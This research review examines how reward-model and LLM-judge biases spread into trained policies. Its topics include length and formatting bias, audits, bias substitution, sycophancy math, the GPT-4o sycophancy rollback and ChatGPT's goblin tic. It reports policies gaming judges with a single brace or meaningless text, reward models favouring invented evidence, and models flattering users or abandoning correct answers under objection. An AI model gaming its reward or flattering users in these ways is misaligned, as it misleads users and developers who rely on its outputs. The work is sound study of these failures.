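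A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test isn't necessarily better to train against. Wang's judges were general-purpose models not trained to grade. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used judges fine-tuned to check mathematics, and policies learned to fool them by outputting a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge without this fine-tuning stayed stable through the same kind of training.

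## Length, formatting and other surface features

Many of the best-documented judge errors involve surface features, such as an answer's length, its layout and how confident it sounds. A policy can change these easily. Even when it can't solve a problem, it can write a longer answer or put the key terms in bold.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the benefit of training against a reward model came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO, on three datasets. WebGPT has web questions with human-rated answers, Stack has technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues in which a language model wrote one deliberately good reply and one deliberately bad one.

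| Setting | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The third column comes from sorting answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each bucket. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, or about 2% of the total increase. That share is a rough figure because few WebGPT answers from before training were similar in length to those from after. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, the share was 15%. Stack's answers started close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from writing more.

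The last column comes from policies that never saw a learned judge. Their reward was

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

where L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. Both win rates are against the model before training, as estimated by a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. By this measure, the learned judge added almost nothing to what a token count provides.

Even if the annotators also like long answers, that doesn't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight samples from the untrained model gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully.

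Balancing the WebGPT training pairs by length to remove the length preference cut the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. That reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation. Changes to PPO shortened the answers, but the answers were still always longer than before training.

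### Formatting

A judge can learn a strong preference for a format from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair containing a given format from a preference dataset. They then added a few pairs that showed the same answer with and without the format, and labelled the formatted version as better. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained without the added pairs chose the list 51% of the time when two answers differed only in format. This rose to 71.5% when list pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for bold type rose from 57.5% to 88%. So few pairs are probably enough because they differ only in format and nothing else in the data counts against the preference.

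Zhang and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against these judges, mostly with DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. In offline training, the judge ranks answers that the starting policy wrote before training, while in online training it ranks new answers that the policy writes after each round. After one online round with 20,000 prompts, the policy used bold and lists about as much as after offline training on 60,000. Later rounds increased both further, and PPO also raised them above the offline level. Each online round can build on the last because it starts from a policy that already formats more heavily. Best-of-n sampling also exploited the judges' preferences.

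Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used a lot of bold and lists, and it used more after offline training, even against the judge with no added pairs. Removing formatted examples from the judge's training data did not prevent this increase.

### Audits of newer reward models

Readers may like lists too, so a judge's preference for them isn't necessarily an error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared judges with people on length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite with the original, cancels some of the accidental changes that rewriting introduces. Three people, four open reward models and three commercial LLM judges evaluated each pair.

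The judges preferred the answer with more list structure 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too. They disagreed on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. A judge's strongest preference can therefore be one of its smaller biases. The tests by Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result, so they can't distinguish a strong preference from a large bias.

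The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models, when only one answer had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference compared with the judges' much stronger one.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, four of them at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. To test for length bias, it compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with two correct ones, about 170 and 480 words long. The oldest reward model favoured the long version. Several newer ones had the opposite bias, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

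All five judges penalized uncertainty. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average, and they preferred wrong answers without a hedge to the same answers with one. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, the judges also preferred a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when the user had suggested it.

The audit also found two less familiar biases. When the same options appeared in a different order, the judges' preferences shifted by 2 to 28%, depending on the judge and position. Scores also varied with how typical a text was of a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues measured this as the probability that one model assigned to the text, relative to the probabilities that nine others assigned to it. The correlations with reward averaged about 0.1, but each judge had some with magnitudes between 0.2 and 0.4.

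These audits tested features that researchers had picked in advance. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automated the search. A language model looks at sampled answers with their rewards and proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward but makes a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the answer. A language model then writes variations on the best candidate features, and the cycle repeats.

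The search was run on Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. Of 17 candidate preferences, 10 held up on new prompts. One was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to political questions. The search found it by starting from a typing error in a sampled answer. Typing errors lowered the reward, but a variation on them, extra spacing, raised it.

The reward model also favored made-up evidence. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with that lead would win about 93% of comparisons. Claude preferred the version with invented details only 15.6% of the time.

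The same judge favored lists by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides but by 0.02 on a broad mix of prompts, so an audit using only the broad mix would have missed this preference. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a later search with a stricter filter, which keeps a candidate bias only if the reward model's choice contradicts a human preference and edits in both directions confirm the effect.

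### Which biases a policy can act on

A policy can lengthen its answers, drop its hedges, agree with the user or invent a source, but it can't control the order in which a judge sees competing answers, because the developer's software sets that. If the software shuffles them, the judge's preference for the first answer becomes noise. On a multiple-choice question, however, the policy could learn to choose whichever position the judge favours, although it can't move the correct option.

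Training may not amplify a feature that a model can produce but rarely does. Language models hardly ever put three spaces between words, so under the covariance rule a judge's preference for this spacing has almost no effect at the start. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy caution that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the text that earns the reward is too far from what it normally writes. Invented details are a greater concern, since language models already produce them.

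A judge's preference for one model family's style affects training only if some of the policy's answers are more typical of that style than others, because raising the score of every answer by the same amount has no effect on training.

### Removing one bias

Developers usually try to remove the biases they find, but this can strengthen other biases. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model called FsfairX and a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to remove several biases. In the fine-tuned version, the preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

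Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned judges on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was always the worse answer. The judges' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and it fell most for vagueness. But disagreement rose by four to five percentage points for list structure and flattery, because the judges had started out preferring these features no more than people did.

Fein and colleagues edited the judge's internal representation instead of retraining it. Before producing a score, a reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long vector of numbers, h. They averaged h over answers with a feature and over matching answers without it, and took the difference between the averages, scaled to length one, as the feature's direction p. They then removed that direction:

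h′ = h − α · (p·h) · p

where p·h measures how far h points along p, and α = 1 removes that component completely. This reduced the length and uncertainty biases, and the order bias in three of the five judges. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to between 69.3% and 70.1%, depending on the bias removed.

Removal worked less well where the direction also carried useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues measured whether judges preferred expressions of high confidence on the questions they could answer. Fully removing the direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one judge but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. They also found no setting that reduced agreement with a user's wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

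None of these results shows what happens when a policy trains against the corrected judge. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested that for a simple length penalty. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the same Skywork judge in which the automated search had found the preference for invented details. The judge has 8 billion parameters, so it was larger than the policy. The reward was

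r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · tokens(y) / 100

Four policies were trained for 600 steps each at every value of the length penalty λ. At λ = 8, cutting an answer by 34 tokens earned 2.7 points, slightly more than the judge's average bonus for invented details.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
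| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But on open questions the policy became less accurate and more confident, and its stated confidence predicted less well which answers were right. None of these changes happened without the penalty. The policy's tendency to abandon correct answers when a user objected did not change significantly.

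Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: removing one bias from the reward redirects the optimization pressure to another. They point out that a length penalty discourages hedges, because hedges take up tokens, and that reward models already favour confident wording. But the pressure doesn't always go to confidence. They cite an earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues in which the same kind of penalty ended in over-cautious refusals.

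The run shows that the penalty did harm, but not how. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points. A preference for confident wording wouldn't obviously make a policy get more trivia questions wrong, so the drop in accuracy needs another explanation. The four policies trained at λ = 8 also varied a lot, with an interval for average accuracy from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes were within or close to the range expected by chance.

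The penalty also addressed a fairly small problem. Without it, answers grew by only 12 tokens, compared with 130 in the WebGPT runs of 2023, although a 256-token cap limited how far they could grow. At λ = 8, the penalty shortened answers to well below their original length. The judge was larger than the policy, so the experiment didn't test whether a small judge would make substitution worse.

### Why an audit can miss a relocated bias

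Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two policies, one trained against the original judge and one against the corrected judge. They look at true quality and at unwanted traits other than the one the correction targets:

| | Other unwanted traits unchanged | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Quality unchanged | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
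| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The λ = 8 policies fall in the bottom right cell. The right-hand column counts changes in either direction, so it would also include a correction that happened to reduce a second bias. An added category covers corrections whose outcome depends on which answers the developer used to design them.

The paper's main theoretical result is that no test on a fixed set of answers, the audit distribution, can reliably distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. The proof uses a simple judge whose score is length + confidence + quality, each scaled to variance one. The three are unrelated in the audit set, and the correction deletes the length term. An audit then shows that length no longer affects the score and that nothing else about the judge has changed.

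What training does depends on the policy's own answers. If the three traits are normally distributed there, deleting the length term changes the outcome of ideal training by

change in confidence = −β · Cov(length, confidence)

change in quality = −β · Cov(length, quality)

where β is the optimization pressure and the covariances run over the starting policy's answers. This is the covariance rule again, applied to the part of the reward that the developer removed.

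Suppose one policy's longer answers are more accurate but contain more hedges, so that length has a covariance of −0.5 with confidence and 0.5 with quality. At β = 1, the correction raises this policy's confidence by 0.5 and lowers its quality by 0.5. Suppose another policy's longer answers are mostly padding, so that length has a covariance of 0 with confidence and −0.5 with quality. The same correction raises that policy's quality by 0.5 and doesn't change its confidence. Every audit score is the same in both cases, because the judge, the correction and the audit set are the same. Knowing the true quality of each audited answer wouldn't help predict the correction's effect, because that depends on how length varies with other traits in the policy's own answers.

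Developers can still learn something before training, because the proof assumes an audit set that differs from what the policy writes. A developer who knows β can sample answers from the starting policy and reweight them by e^(β·r) to estimate the outcome under each version of the judge. The covariance forecasts for edited reward models worked in a similar way. Such estimates become unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

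A second theorem shows that measuring quality and the other unwanted traits in both trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The developer still has to decide which traits to measure, and a bias could move to one that isn't measured.

An audit that pools answers to different prompts can miss length bias among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score across five judges from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n compares, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On mathematics problems, one judge's best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after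 the correction.

Removing the length direction from the judge's representation did better in the same test. It reduced the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval to 0.04 on average. Measured by length-adjusted win rate, the selected answers improved for four of the five judges and got worse for the fifth. So correcting a single bias can work, but the result varies by judge.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show that its correction worked. Twelve showed that the resulting policy's quality improved but did not track a stated list of other unwanted traits, and five showed that quality fell in at least one setting. The researchers recommend testing a corrected judge with best-of-n or a short training run, on at least two starting policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

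Some newer methods correct several biases at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five style-related biases together, including length and the number of paragraphs. *BiasReducer* (2026) chooses which corrections to apply for each new dataset. Correcting more biases leaves fewer known ones for training to amplify, but the impossibility argument still applies if developers check the corrections only on fixed answers.

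## Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by endorsing a false belief or praising weak work. Unlike length or bold type, it depends on the prompt as well as the answer. "Yes, that's right" can be correct or sycophantic depending on the question, and a judge can tell which only if it can work out the truth for itself. Researchers have studied how this bias can pass from the people who compare answers to the reward model trained on their choices, and from the reward model to the policy.

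### What raters and preference models chose in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a bias towards agreement with the user in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or agreed better with the user's beliefs. A regression on these labels predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

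No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training can greatly amplify an effect of that size. A feature that wins 56% of comparisons earns 0.24 points under the Bradley–Terry formula, and ideal training at β = 5 would more than triple the odds that an answer has that feature.

The next test used the preference model that Anthropic had trained Claude 2 against. In each of 266 prompts, a user stated a misconception. To make the sycophantic answers persuasive, the researchers sampled 4,096 for each prompt and kept the one that another preference model scored highest. Claude 2's preference model scored these above corrections that gave no explanation 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates the bias, because the lack of an explanation itself made those corrections less helpful. Corrections with an explanation usually scored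 higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

Crowd-workers also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Five workers rated each pair, without internet access. They were rating someone else's conversation, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. Either the sycophantic answer persuaded them or they already shared the misconception.

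The effects on the policy were mixed. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy: giving warmer feedback on a text because the user likes it (feedback sycophancy), shifting answers toward the user's suggestion (answer sycophancy), and repeating the user's mistakes, such as naming the wrong author of a poem (mimicry). When they took up to 32 samples from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one the preference model scored highest, answer sycophancy and mimicry fell. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose. Mimicry could move in opposite directions under the same judge because the two procedures used different starting policies and prompts.

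The preference model also made better choices when the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Its ordinary scores therefore didn't reflect everything it could detect. In a harder test, the researchers instructed the policy to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers per misconception. Among the hardest misconceptions, about three-quarters had at least one truthful answer, but the preference model picked a truthful answer for only about a quarter.

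### From rater bias to a reward gap

These results show a tilt in the raters and another in the preference model, but not how one becomes the other. Shapira and colleagues work this out for prompts that contain a false belief. They divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only comparisons between one of each can shift the average score of one group relative to the other. For these mixed pairs, they average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

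B = average of log[ P(y₁ beats y₀) / P(y₀ beats y₁) ]

where y₁ agrees and y₀ corrects. If the Bradley–Terry formula can represent the raters' preferences exactly, and the data are unlimited, B equals the reward gap, meaning the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. Raters who choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair produce a gap of 0.41 points.

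How often agreement wins doesn't determine whether the reward model scores agreement or correction higher on average. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of the pairs that contain one answer of each kind, but the average log-odds of agreement winning are about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

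Real preferences rarely fit the formula exactly, and Shapira and colleagues also bound the damage from a poor fit:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the gap could be up to 0.22 points smaller than B. A mild rater bias could therefore disappear in a badly fitting reward model. In one constructed example, B is 0.32 but the fitted gap is slightly negative.

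Collecting more labels averages out random disagreement between raters, but not a bias they share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this point to stress and other working conditions that could shift many raters' choices in the same direction. They propose an audit for such shifts but have no data yet on whether the shifts occur.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They don't test this, but it would matter for products that learn from their own users' ratings.

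### From the reward gap to the policy

Let m₁ be the average of e^(β·r) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. By the covariance rule, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Light training therefore makes agreement more common when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition.

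If a few agreeing answers get very high scores, strong training can push a model toward agreement even when corrections score higher on average. Sharma and colleagues' test suggests that such answers exist, since each sycophantic answer that beat an explained correction was the best of 4,096 answers.

The flip can also favour corrections. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. If 5% of corrections score 3, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.4 at β = 1 but fall by about two-thirds at β = 2.

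The size of the shift also depends on how often the policy agrees before training:

change in share = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers and Z is the same average as in the covariance rule. A policy that almost never agrees with a false belief therefore shifts little, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge is largely protected.

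A model's confidence in its answer may give much less protection against agreeing with a mistaken user when the user objects after the model has answered. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and measured confidence by how far each model's answer led the alternatives. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, and X was wrong, post-trained models switched to X on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right, but rarely on those where they were most confident. When the same sentence came as a reply to the model's answer, they switched on 61% to 100%. In that case, OLMo-2 gave up all of its most confident answers, the released Mistral and Llama models gave up nearly all of theirs, and the released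 Qwen2.5 model gave up only about a quarter.

This is consistent with the formula, because p is the chance of agreeing given the whole conversation, including the objection. A developer therefore can't estimate p from how confidently the policy answers a neutral question.

### Does the gap predict the drift?

To see how common reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from the evaluation set Sharma and colleagues released, and drew on trivia, common misconceptions and multiple-choice mathematics. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to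 be accurate.

On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions. It was similar for all three reward models, so a larger judge didn't help within this range.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy that had not been through reinforcement learning. As n grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as predicted. This result isn't very surprising, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But it shows that a gap measured on one model's deliberately written answers can predict how agreement changes in another model's ordinary answers.

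A PPO-trained version of the same policy was also more sycophantic than the original across the full set of prompts. It came from a separate public training run, so it is weaker evidence that the measured gaps caused the increase.

The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain. Shapira and colleagues warn that answers written to support the user may be more encouraging or less hedged, and they did not control for length or sentiment. In 1,817 of their about 8,300 prompts, the user suggests the correct answer. Both sets of instructions should produce correct answers to those prompts, so a positive gap there would mostly reflect style.

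### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

If a developer can't remove the bias from the raters, one option is to charge the policy for agreeing with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest charge that keeps agreement from rising:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y)

λ(x) = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

A is 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief in the prompt and 0 otherwise. This reward produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. The relative probabilities among the agreeing answers are the same as after ordinary training, and so are those among the corrections.

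Suppose half the starting answers agree with the user, and the judge scores them one point higher than otherwise equal corrections. At β = 1, training without the penalty would raise agreement to 73%. With λ = 1, agreement stays at 50%, and the average score, before subtracting the penalty, is 0.23 points lower. Quality doesn't fall, because the answers are otherwise equal. But λ cancels the agreeing group's whole advantage, so if some agreeing answers score well because they are clearer, training also weakens the incentive for clarity.

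The penalty only holds agreement at its starting level, so a policy that was sycophantic before training stays sycophantic. It also requires a developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. A detector for this is another judge that training can exploit, and soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. Setting λ separately for every prompt would take too many resources at scale, while a single λ for all prompts is practical but only keeps average agreement from rising.

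Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made best-of-n selections less sycophantic. The effect of their penalty on other traits is not yet known, and it is worth checking because the length penalty made a policy less accurate on trivia.

### Sycophancy from before preference training

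A sycophantic model needn't have learned the trait from a judge. Sharma and colleagues already found sycophancy at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each training stage of three open models. Before preference training, these models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers. The table gives the change in sycophancy, in percentage points, from the end of fine-tuning to the end of preference training:

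| Measure | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Validates the user when giving advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Scores were already between 51% and 92% before this stage. Yao and colleagues also found that preference training had no consistent effect on how often models dropped a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason. This behavior was largely absent from the pretrained models they could test. In Tülu 3 it was strongest after fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage.

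This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy in small open models. It is weaker evidence about training against a judge, because these models' preference stages used DPO or a related method on fixed pairs instead of reinforcement learning against a reward model. Some of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had been through preference training, so the raters' bias may have entered through that data.

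The results are compatible with the reward-gap account. Yang and colleagues extracted a direction for sycophancy from each model's internal representation and found that the preferred answers in the preference data lay further along it, on average, than the rejected ones. The data therefore leaned towards sycophancy even where the model's behaviour barely changed. If most prompts favour correction, as in Shapira and colleagues' measurements, the effects on different prompts can largely cancel.

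### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

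OpenAI published two explanations of the failure. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called that account "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can't rate answers during training, so a model presumably had to predict their ratings, though OpenAI doesn't describe one.

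OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This could happen even if each change looked safe alone. Suppose the original mix of signals scores agreeing answers 0.3 points below corrections, a reward gap of −0.3, and each of two changes adds 0.2 points for agreement. Either change alone leaves the gap at −0.1, so light training still reduces agreement, but both together raise it to +0.1, so training increases agreement. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most biased rewards.

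OpenAI's automated evaluations did not track sycophancy, but the company also tried the model with a small number of users. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that had gone into the reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing an answer style that users rate too highly. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

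Some outside evidence supports blaming the thumbs data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chat model in production, found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. A reward model trained on these ratings learned to favour such flattery, a problem the developers recognised from ChatGPT. The model's scores had at first correlated well with those of their ordinary reward model. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using user signals as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and kept them only as an extra score for ranking sampled answers.

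OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may not avoid the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) chose heart reactions as a training signal partly because they correlate with whether users come back. But people may also return to a model because it agrees with them.

OpenAI was in a position to know the dates, the added signal and the missing tests. Its causal explanation is less certain. The company called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or any measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. Neither mentions repeating the training without the thumbs signal, which would show how much that signal contributed.

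## ChatGPT's goblins: a small taste that spread

A year after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI traced another unwanted habit to a reward signal, this time with more measurements. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, ChatGPT increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user called pants2 quoted "legal goblins" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins" from recent chats. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for Nerdy, an optional personality used in only a small minority of answers.

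After the GPT-5.1 launch, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation had flagged the change, and it didn't look alarming at the time.

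GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in one user-selected personality, Nerdy. Its system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy response.

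That concentration could have causes other than a reward. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompt encourages whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more than other users. Those factors explain the growth over time less well. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* cites a 3,881% rise in goblin mentions under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, taken from OpenAI's chart. If the prompt and its users stayed much the same, something in training must have changed.

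### Finding the reward

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers containing neither. Comparing answers to the same task matters because a request for a fantasy story might produce both more goblins and higher scores than a request for tax advice. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

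OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favour creatures only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 1.3% slightly overstates the case against chance, because OpenAI was looking for whichever reward signal stood out. The 76.2% also doesn't measure the size of the preference, so an average advantage of a hundredth of a point would count the same as one of two points.

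The comparison doesn't show that the judge rewarded the word itself. Answers with a goblin in them may also contain more jokes and livelier comparisons, and the judge may have rewarded those. This hardly matters for predicting what training will do, because under the covariance rule a trait can spread when answers containing it score higher, whatever in those answers raises the score.

The reason the judge favored goblins matters more for the repair. If the judge rewards creature words, removing that preference should be enough. If it rewards conspicuous playfulness, and goblins score well only because they are playful, a judge that ignored goblins could still promote some other tic. OpenAI later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's tic words, which fits either explanation. Replacing each goblin with an ordinary noun and scoring the answer again would help separate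 the two, but OpenAI reports no such test.

The habit probably didn't begin with the Nerdy reward. OpenAI says it may have started before GPT-5.1, and Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger who searched old ChatGPT conversations, found goblins and gremlins going back to GPT-4o. The blogger also points out that people on Tumblr and Reddit call themselves goblins, so the usage already appeared in ordinary web text. One person's chat history is weak evidence of a trend, but it is enough to show that the starting rate was above zero, so a reward could multiply it.

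### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions under the Nerdy prompt doubled from 10% of answers to 20%, mentions without it might rise from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

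The covariance rule doesn't predict this spread because it describes ideal training, which finds the best distribution of answers for each prompt separately. In that case, a reward that applies only under one prompt shouldn't change the answers to other prompts. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after another, even if the word was never rewarded there.

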